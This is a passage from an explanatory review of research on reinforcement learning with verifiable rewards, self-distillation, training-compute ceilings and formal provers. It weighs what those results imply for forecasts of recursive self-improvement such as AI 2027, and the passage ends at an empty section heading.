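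Early in the same run, the model also became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model had no correct solutions to learn from on these problems. Training made its failed attempts less likely, which made other attempts more likely.

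The full method puts nearly all its weight on such problems. It raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points on four tests without lowering pass@256 on any. On three of the tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Developers can therefore avoid most of the loss, but there is less evidence that the method widens the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum as another way to reach problems on which every attempt fails.

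### New abilities from combinations of old ones

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new kinds of problems by combining skills it already has. They invented rules for changing strings of letters, so that the model couldn't have met the tasks before. They first taught it the separate rules, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one rule to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs of rules it had not practised and chains of more than two. It could also combine skills in a different task, as long as it already had that task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities.

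*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* makes a closer comparison with search, using a small model trained from scratch on chains of symbol replacements. The researchers therefore knew everything the model had seen and could check every step it wrote. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts. Retraining the model on its own correct answers, the method closest to expert iteration, helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

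The effect also appears outside invented tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Compared with training on single problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning taught models to solve larger puzzles and to use forms of solution missing from their training, though some forms remained difficult.

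Other experiments found limits to what training adds. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning took a model from two-part problems to longer chains only if the model had seen some two-part examples beforehand. Without them it gained nothing, even though it had the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy on each, and found that they mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks improves the separate skills more readily than practising the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks. The choice of training problems seems to matter a great deal, since models learn to combine skills when they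 practise combining them.

No experiment in this group shows a model producing a kind of solution that was new to it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model passed every test on 60–70% of problems with unfamiliar combinations of features, but on almost none of those that required a qualitatively different solution. *OMEGA* also found near-zero accuracy in most settings that required a new strategy.

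### The dispute in late 2026

To identify what training changes, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its preferred next token differed from that of its RLVR-trained version, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's choice. With one attempt per problem, the base model alone solved 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third of the gain. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), forcing a base model to begin with two set tokens raised its MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, above the 75% of its trained version.

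These results suggest that the base model can carry out most of the reasoning but rarely starts or redirects it well. Simple sharpening, which makes a model favour its own most likely outputs, does not explain the whole gain, since Zhang and colleagues tried it directly and found no consistent improvement on AIME. Their combination solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model, so most of the gain in accuracy is possible without the full loss of variety.

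*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model solved only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts. It attributes most of the effect of short training to better formatting, and reports a modest gain in reasoning when training continues.

On the open models and fixed problem sets researchers had tested by late 2026, standard RLVR mainly made existing solutions more frequent. It can also add ability, since some models have learned combinations that their base versions almost never produced. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens outside designed tasks. Nearly all the experiments compare one trained model with one starting model, so they don't show whether small additions build on each other over several generations.

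### Getting past a plateau with hints

Even after long training, a model may fail some problems on every attempt, and more of the same training is unlikely to help. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) define a model's unsolved set as the problems it never answers correctly in K attempts. They trained two Qwen3 models by RLVR until progress stopped, then tested each on a collection of difficult problems with K = 64. The 8-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 197 problems, and the 4-billion-parameter model on 628.

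Each problem came with a reference solution. Showing it to the model makes correct answers easy to get, but the model then writes steps that it would have no reason to take without the solution. It may even refer to a hint that won't be there in the test. The researchers therefore used the solution only to guide the model's own failed attempts:

1. The model compares a failed attempt with the reference solution and writes a hint that describes the error and a way forward without giving the answer.
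2. The program finds places in the attempt where the hint would most change the model's next token, picks one of the top ten, and deletes everything after it.
3. The model continues from there with the hint in view, but may use only tokens to which it would give more than 2% probability without the hint.
4. A verifier keeps the result if it is correct. Otherwise the new attempt goes through the same steps, for up to four rounds.

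If q(v) is the probability of token v with the hint and p(v) the probability without it, the third step samples from

q′(v) = q(v) / (sum of q over all tokens with p above 0.02)

and gives every other token a probability of zero. Suppose the hinted model gives three tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the unhinted model gives them 1%, 30% and 40%. The first is excluded, and the other two get 67% and 33%. Every step is then one the model might plausibly have taken, although the whole solution may be far beyond the reach of sampling. If a solution depends on ten choices that each have a 10% probability, the model will make all ten about once in 10 billion attempts.

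With at most 64 such continuations per problem, the method found correct solutions to 147 of the 197 problems, or 75%. Another 128 ordinary attempts solved only one. Repeated correction was important, since using all 64 continuations for first corrections solved 102. Without the 2% rule, the hinted model solved 93% of the problems in the first round, but its attempts contained an average of 25 phrases that gave away the hidden help. With the rule, it solved 32%, and its attempts contained almost no such phrases.

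Wu, Kong and colleagues then trained the models on these solutions and resumed RLVR. The scores are average accuracy on three recent mathematics competitions, at each method's best point.

| Model | Before RLVR | RLVR alone | After the new solutions and more RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.8% | 61.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 46.2% | 52.2% | 57.4% |

The gains of 4.9 and 5.2 points are large compared with the original gains from RLVR. But pass@8 rose by only 1.2 points for the larger model, about one extra problem, and by 6.6 for the smaller one. The larger model therefore seems mostly to have become more reliable, while the smaller one also solved more problems. The method needs a reference solution for every problem, so it can't by itself take a model past what people or stronger systems have already solved. The researchers ran the procedure once and did not test whether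 it would work again at the next plateau.

### When a model learns not to doubt

Training on solutions written with access to the answer can also damage how a model reasons. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve 100 problems with and without the full solution. When given the solution, the model wrote 1,900 tokens per problem instead of about 13,000, and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 9 times instead of 182.

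They then trained copies of the model on 800 solutions of each kind. All 1,600 were correct.

| Training solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the full solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

As in Search-E1, a teacher that can see the answer is a poor model for a student that can't. Here the student learns the teacher's confident style but still makes mistakes, and it loses the habit that would have helped it catch them. The same happened in self-distillation, where a copy of the model that can see the solution corrects the model's own responses, as in Yin and colleagues' method. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while ordinary RLVR raised it slightly.

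Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing doubt was a cause by penalising ten words that express doubt during ordinary RLVR. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. The same group's *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) had models solve problems without expressing doubt, then trained them on the correct solutions. One model's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 3.3%.

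Self-distillation had looked much better in earlier work on chemistry, where it raised scores and shortened responses. The 2,400 training questions in that work were of only six types, and the test questions were of the same types. When a problem closely resembles the training problems, a model can follow a known method without much checking. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics when they varied the number of training problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. But accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell, and the drop was largest with the fewest training problems.

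Repeating the cycle could make this worse. When the teacher was updated during training, even slowly, responses shortened further and accuracy fell more than with a fixed teacher. A student that expresses less uncertainty becomes the next teacher, and the next student learns to express even less. Yin and colleagues found the opposite with their updated teacher, but their model started with short answers and learned to write longer ones with more corrections. Updating the teacher may strengthen whichever tendency the first rounds produce.

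A developer who checked only the training score, or a test made of similar problems, could mistake several rounds of this for progress. The next search would also be less effective, because a model that writes less and rarely reconsiders searches less in each attempt. Testing every generation on unfamiliar kinds of problem would reveal the loss. Training on more varied problems reduced the loss, but even with about 14,000 different problems, the self-distilled model scored below the original on unfamiliar ones.

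## Evidence from large-scale training of reasoning models

AI companies train their models on more problems, and with far more computation, than most academic researchers can afford. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. This was 3.75% of the computation DeepSeek had used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI increased the computation it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1, its first reasoning model, and o3.

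Large-scale training of reasoning models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which repeats the cycle of search and training in thousands of small steps, one for each batch of problems. Long runs can therefore reach a limit to improvement that small experiments end too early to show.

### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such runs, most of them with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others from the same collection. Since the collection was fixed, a longer run meant more passes over the same problems. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

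R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 training steps. Fitting the curve to the first half gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, and the second half followed the prediction closely. With that value of B, the model has made 76% of its gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times. A power law fitted to the same first half predicted that the model would eventually solve everything, but the model's actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

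The 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate levels off at 64.5% (A = 0.645), so more training of the same kind would still leave it failing about 35% of its attempts. Some levelling off is inevitable because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but that limit doesn't explain a ceiling this low. If R₀ were 0 and A were 1, the S-curve would be a straight line on the Elo scale, with the model and the problem as the two players, and the rating would rise by 400 × B, or 680 points, with every tenfold increase in compute. The ratings of Hex and Connect Four players rose along straight lines like this until the players neared perfect play.

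### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues varied the training method to see which choices change the ceiling and which only change how fast the model approaches it.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Passes the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute |
| Limit on generated text raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
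| More attempts in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little emphasis in the results |
| Writing and training at the same time, with less waiting | About the same | Much faster |
| Different scaling of the rewards | About the same | About the same |

A plateau in training can easily be mistaken for the limit of what a model can learn. One set of GPUs wrote the solutions and another trained the model, using different software, so rounding error led the two to compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. These differences distorted the updates, and the pass rate leveled off at 0.52. KataGo's networks similarly stopped improving until its developers cut the learning rate.

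The ceiling depended less on any single choice once the researchers had combined their best choices into one method. When they undid the choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, most versions reached nearly the same pass rate, but at different speeds. The arithmetic fix no longer made much difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one.

Some methods that looked better early in training levelled off at lower performance. Small-batch runs, for example, led at first, but large-batch runs later overtook them. The small-batch runs stopped improving early on outside tests, even as their pass rate on problems like the training ones kept rising.

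The larger model's advantage resembles the pattern in Hex, where progress came from larger networks overtaking smaller ones. But the figure of one sixth doesn't include pre-training, which also takes more compute for a larger model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted both stages in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles.

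Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it, and the two rankings matched almost perfectly. Models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same link between pre-training and later gains.

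How far the cycle can go therefore depends partly on the training that comes before it. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on hard puzzles could lift a right move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. Miłosz and colleagues recovered none of the right moves that their chess policy had rated below 5%. The two results are compatible because a move can enter the top three without becoming the first choice, and because Shen and colleagues' models wrote out several lines of play before moving. Their training also made wrong moves more likely on the hard puzzles, and the models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

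### Two forecasts from the same run

Most training runs end before their ceiling is visible, so researchers have to infer it from the earlier part of the curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well this works. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps and fitted its scores with both the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling.

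A straight line and an S-curve both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, though they predict very different gains from further training. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a model trained on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems levelled off, as the S-curve predicted.

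Predictions for mathematics were more accurate than those for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically why both curves fit. In their model of training, the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises along an S-curve, and any short stretch of it is nearly straight. The straight-line gains in training scores that Meta reported for its Muse Spark model therefore do not show that the gains would continue without limit.

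How predictable progress looks also depends on how it is measured. In the video games that Zheng and colleagues studied, Elo ratings from small runs predicted those of much larger runs, but average game scores did not. A model's average score can stay flat and then jump because a game's designers attached large rewards to a few events. Test scores for language models can mislead in the same way when a benchmark contains many problems of similar difficulty.

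### More training or more thinking

Developers can use extra compute to train a model or to let it reason longer about each question. In October 2025 Toby Ord compared the two using charts that OpenAI had published for o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised the score on the AIME math exam from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

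The second line, for training compute, is half as steep, so Ord estimated that raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 supported this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a similar 10,000-fold increase. As a rule of thumb, ten times more reinforcement learning improves the score as much as about three times more thinking.

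The exchange was much better in Hex, where ten times more training replaced fifteen times more search. This is probably partly because Jones could use a larger network whenever the compute budget grew, while a reinforcement-learning run usually keeps the same model. The kinds of search also differ. Reinforcement learning taught o1 to use a longer chain of reasoning, so part of the gain from training appears only when the model thinks for longer. Ord attributes most of the improvement in early reasoning models to this longer thinking, including one case where the reasoning became about 30 times longer.

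Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because it started from a very small share. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, so a tenfold increase would raise the total for both stages by about a third. Once the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close. From there, matching the improvement from one early GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

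These estimates come from a few charts, mostly of one mathematics competition, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the first chart. The estimates also assume that the training method stays the same. Khatri and colleagues changed the method and raised both the ceiling and the speed of improvement. Their 8-billion-parameter model needed about 13 times more compute to go from a tenth to nine tenths of its total gain. That curve is far steeper than o1's, but it ends much sooner. OpenAI's 10,000-fold range includes two models, which may have differed in more than the amount of training.

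The comparison also assumes that the compute used for thinking produces only a single answer, whereas iterated distillation uses the answers to train the next model. Suppose a developer lets a model think 100 times longer than usual on a million training problems, and users later ask the next model a billion questions. The extra thinking uses about as much compute as 100 million ordinary answers. Giving every user 100 times more thinking would use 1,000 times that amount. Even if the next model kept only a small share of the improvement, the extra training compute might be worthwhile.

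This reply depends on the absorbed share. If the next model learns to give the better answer in the same number of tokens, the developer pays for the search once. If it learns mainly to write longer reasoning, as Yin and colleagues' model did, users pay for the search with every question. Published scores often combine the effects of better training and longer reasoning, because newer models tend to have more of both.

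### Provers with an exact checker

The mathematics programs most similar to AlphaZero write proofs in Lean, where a prover can't earn a reward for reaching a right answer through bad reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, relies on Lean's checking to repeat a cycle of search and training.

Given what remains to be proved, AlphaProof's network proposes next steps and estimates how far the proof is from complete. A tree search tries these steps, and the proof checker Lean rejects any that are invalid. When the search finds a proof, the network trains on it and then guides later searches. AlphaProof also trains on disproofs, so false statements can be as useful to it as true ones.

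Mathematics has no opponent that improves along with the program, so AlphaProof's developers needed another source of suitable problems. They used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but each was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof goes through a second stage of training at test time. A language model writes many variations on the problem, such as simpler versions, special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof repeats its cycle of search and training on these before returning to the original. After people translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the six, including the hardest. The computation took days,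 far longer than human contestants had.

AlphaProof's trained network still relied on search. With a couple of minutes of computation on one of Google's AI chips, it solved about a third of a set of past olympiad problems. With 360 times more search, it solved a little over 40%. Training on variations of the problems, with up to another 1,000 times more computation, raised this to nearly 60%. That last increase came from training and search together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

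Two theorem provers from 2025 allow a rough comparison between training and sampling. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, within 32 attempts per problem, and 88.9% within 8,192. Goedel-Prover-V2, by Lin, Tang and colleagues, reached 88.1% within 32 attempts with a model about 20 times smaller. Better training thus raised the score almost as much as allowing 256 times as many attempts. The two models also had different starting points and data, so repeated rounds of self-improvement do not account for the whole difference.

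Lin and colleagues address two obstacles that stopped smaller experiments. They generate problems of gradually increasing difficulty, so the prover has some it can solve that are still hard enough to teach it something. They average the weights of several versions of the model because its attempts became less varied late in training. Letting the prover read Lean's error messages and correct its proofs raised its score further, to 90.4%.

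Formal provers continued to improve quickly. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved just over half of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, in July 2025, and version 1.5 solved 88% that December. The later version learned to use Lean and search for existing theorems while it worked. The gain came from changes to both the training and the tools, so repeating the cycle can't explain all of it.

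### Training on an earlier model's outputs

DeepSeek-R1 is an early, well-documented case of a company using one model's answers to train others. DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), R1-Zero learned to check and reconsider its work, but produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages.

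To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It then sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones, and combined them with other material to make a set of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek retrained the base model on this set and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning. The process includes a full generation of search and distillation, but DeepSeek did not repeat it many times to see where the gains would stop.

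DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models from other developers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. The smaller model could learn solutions from R1 that it had not found through its own attempts. This is strong evidence that distillation can make cheaper models, but R1 was larger and stronger than its students, so their gains do not show that the cycle can produce a better teacher.

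DeepSeek's later models use distillation differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, using reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of them into one model. The general model writes its own responses, and each specialist gives a probability for every possible next token. Training reduces

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

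where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and wᵢ is the weight of specialist i. Because the student writes the responses, it receives correction in the situations that its own mistakes create. Miłosz and colleagues had identified a mismatch of this kind in chess, where the training games came from a player that made different mistakes.

This distillation replaced a stage in which DeepSeek trained one model on many subjects at once. It combines the specialists' skills, but does not by itself create skills that none of them had. Further progress would have to come from training new specialists with reinforcement learning, or from skills that become more useful when combined. Calculating what share of the specialists' skills the student absorbed would require each specialist's score and the student's.

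For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek trained the same model to answer and to judge its answers. It scores them against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both the answers and the judging. In Sun and colleagues' theory, a verifier that improves along with the solver raises the total possible gain. But if the judge shares the solver's misunderstanding, it may reward the resulting mistakes, so independent tests are still necessary.

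DeepSeek-V4's developers kept search in the finished model, which offers three levels of reasoning effort, from an immediate answer to a mode that explores a problem as thoroughly as possible. A better general model gives the next round of training a better starting point, and users can still choose long reasoning when they need it.

An earlier model's outputs are not always worth training on. DeepSeek removed text by less capable models from the pre-training data for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls such text "implicit duplication" because it mostly restates existing information, and warns that it may do harm over long training. A checked solution to a hard problem adds information that ordinary generated text may lack, because the check selected one answer from many. So the value of earlier outputs depends on how much search and verification went into them.

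### Fast progress with several possible causes

Leading models kept improving through 2026, although Ord's estimates might suggest that progress would soon slow. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, shows how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's models predict text after pre-training, and the error falls over time for both companies. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November that performs substantially better than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

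According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computation goes into the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each in training, often far fewer.

If the models used less compute than outsiders thought, more of their improvement probably came from algorithmic progress, meaning anything that gets more capability from the same compute. This includes better network designs, better data, better reinforcement learning and distillation from earlier models. If one model uses a lot of compute to find solutions and the next trains on them, the second model's training run may look very efficient, because a count of its operations leaves out the search that produced its data. The low totals are therefore compatible with either a large or a small contribution from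 training on earlier models' search results.

Some of the recent progress appears before reinforcement learning begins. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict code from the company's own codebase after pre-training. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Kaplan notes that this measure does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. But pre-training data can include selected outputs from earlier models, so training on the results of those models' search could still have contributed to the faster improvement.

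The timing of progress is also weak evidence about its cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, but companies were also improving their data, tools and network designs in the same period.

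Outsiders have little evidence for separating these causes. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the share falls below 50% after accounting for the additional research computing. Both estimates include the effect of AI writing code and running experiments, so neither measures how much models gain from training on answers found by search.

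Researchers can separate causes more directly by changing one part of the process at a time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of selected training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the proportions may differ for leading models.

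A similar experiment could measure how much the cycle contributes. A developer would train four models with the same compute, two with an old training method and two with a new one. Only one model in each pair would train on answers that the previous generation found by search. Suppose the old method scores 40 without those answers and 48 with them, while the new method scores 55 without them and 66 with them. The answers then add 8 to 11 points, and the new method adds 15 to 18.

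The developer would also need to count the computation used to produce the answers. Another model could use the same amount for its own reinforcement learning, to test whether learning from existing solutions is better than finding them again. The developer should then test every model on new problems with the same limits on thinking, including a test with no written reasoning. Otherwise, a model that thinks for longer could appear to have learned more from the earlier search.

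Repeating the experiment for at least three generations would show whether the benefit of inherited answers shrinks, stays the same or grows. Using small models would make this affordable, but the results could be misleading about large ones. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, some methods that performed best with little compute levelled off at lower performance than others, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison at several scales.

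## What this implies for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

Without the results of such an experiment, forecasters have to judge for themselves how far the cycle could take language models. Some make it central to their accounts of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. Others expect AI to speed up research in general, and would forecast rapid progress even if the cycle stalled.

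### The cycle in AI 2027

The best-known forecast that uses the cycle is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, thousands of copies of its model Agent-2, working as researchers, find a more efficient form of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). The amplification comes from letting a model think for longer, use tools and consult other models. Three datacentres produce training data and two update the model, so more of them are used for search than for learning from its results.

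The result is Agent-3, a superhuman coder that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. Early versions of IDA had worked for years on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In the scenario, models have also become good at judging more subjective things, such as the quality of finished work, so OpenBrain can use IDA on many other tasks.

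Agent-3 also has a new design, which passes lists of thousands of numbers from its later layers back to its early ones. This lets it carry out a long calculation without writing anything down. A language model normally has to write its intermediate steps as tokens, each carrying about 17 bits of information.

The immediate effect on research is smaller than the size of the workforce suggests. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. But its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still take time and each extra coder adds less than the one before.

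The forecasters got the scenario's date by extrapolating the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. IDA is only their explanation of how the trend might continue, so a stall in the IDA cycle would change the date only if no other mechanism kept the trend going.

### Ord's and Gwern's arguments

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord distinguishes two ways to use search in training. A developer can let a model think at length to produce high-quality text, then pre-train the next model on it, which would relieve a shortage of good data and allow ordinary scaling to continue. Or the developer can repeat amplification and distillation many times in quick succession, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ord considers the second a plausible route to explosive growth because each round might take much less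 time than a new pre-training run, and because a language model might improve its general intelligence instead of its skill at one game.

Ord also lists ways the process could fail. Progress might level off early, each new model might need many more parameters, or the rounds might be too slow or too numerous. Developers might also need years of engineering to overcome the obstacles.

In an online comment in January 2025, the writer Gwern Branwen made the related argument that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are mainly useful for generating training data. Every problem such a model solves can become a training example for its successor, and the developer can first cut the dead ends out of the reasoning. A company might therefore gain more from using a strong model internally than from selling access to it. But Gwern acknowledged that the gain might come only once.

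### How well the premises hold up

The amplification step in these arguments is well supported, since search improves almost any imperfect model. There is less evidence that the next model can reach the same answers with much less computation. Monroe and colleagues' chess network gained perhaps 15% of the benefit of search in its single round of training. Yin and colleagues' language model improved mostly by writing longer answers, so it would have to repeat the search every time someone used it. The new design in *AI 2027* could ease the limit on what a network can calculate in one pass, but the model would still do the extra calculation for each answer, though not in words.

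The premise that models can verify subjective work has the weakest support. AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to determine who won. In Chen and colleagues' physics experiment, all the language models that trained without an outside check stopped improving, even with hundreds of GPU-hours. DeepSeek now trains a model to judge its own answers against written criteria, but has not shown that repeated rounds of this keep producing real gains.

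Programming lies between these cases. Tests can show that a program works, but not that it is secure, clear and what the person wanted. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that whatever method solves it for coding might also work for research. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 30% chance that the step from coder to researcher is a scientific problem, for example because research is too hard to evaluate with existing methods. In that case, they think people working without AI would need about 2 to 15 years to solve it.

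The evidence on Ord's five possible failures is mixed.

| Possible failure | Evidence for it | Evidence that developers can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Early plateau | Most language models gained little after two or three rounds | KataGo's 40-block network gained 229 points when its developers cut the learning rate |
| Growing parameter counts | In Connect Four, the best network was about four times larger for each tenfold increase in compute | Leela's BT3 network was 166 points stronger than BT1 at about the same size |
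| Slow rounds | Large language models take far longer to train than a small Go network | AlphaGo Zero finished a batch of self-play about every 50 minutes |
| Too many rounds | AlphaGo Zero's long run had about 1,160 batches | Reinforcement learning fits thousands of small rounds into one training run |
| Years of engineering | KataGo's developers changed almost every part of the program over six years | A small team at DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero |

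A forecast of explosive improvement would be least plausible if each stage of progress needed a network with many more parameters. A company could then advance only as quickly as it added chips or found better designs. Improvement could continue for years, but not as fast as AlphaGo Zero improved in its 40 days of training.

The time each round takes also matters. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasting model to account for the training needed to put a software improvement into use. This made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

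Gwern's view that reasoning models can serve as sources of training data has held up well. DeepSeek trained R1 and several smaller models largely on an earlier model's answers. Gwern's suggestion to remove dead ends from that data looks riskier, because Kim and colleagues found that a model trained on correct solutions with little sign of doubt became much worse at hard mathematics. Gwern's caveat is also consistent with the research on repeated attempts. If training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, developers can get that gain only once from each base model. Further gains then depend on new combinations of skills or a better supply of problems.

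### Two loops

The term "recursive self-improvement" covers two processes that are easy to confuse. In the cycle of search and distillation, the developers fix the network design, the problems and the verifier, and only the policy changes. In AI research, people or AI systems change all of these, as well as the training method.

In KataGo and Leela, the cycle of search and training slowed several times, and human researchers restarted progress with a larger network, a lower learning rate, new training targets or a different design. Forecasts of rapid recursive self-improvement usually assume that AI systems will do this work in future, and faster.

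In *AI 2027*, each of the two loops improves the other. Agent-2's copies discover an efficient form of IDA through research, and IDA then produces a better researcher. Agent-3 also writes new training environments for skills it lacks, such as choosing good experiments. In one, a thousand copies receive a few hundred GPUs and a set of research challenges, and score higher for more impressive progress. The research loop is thus supposed to provide the harder problems and better verifiers that the cycle needs. Most of the language-model experiments had no such source, so their plateaus are weak evidence about a cycle whose problems and verifiers keep improving.

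### When research speeds itself up

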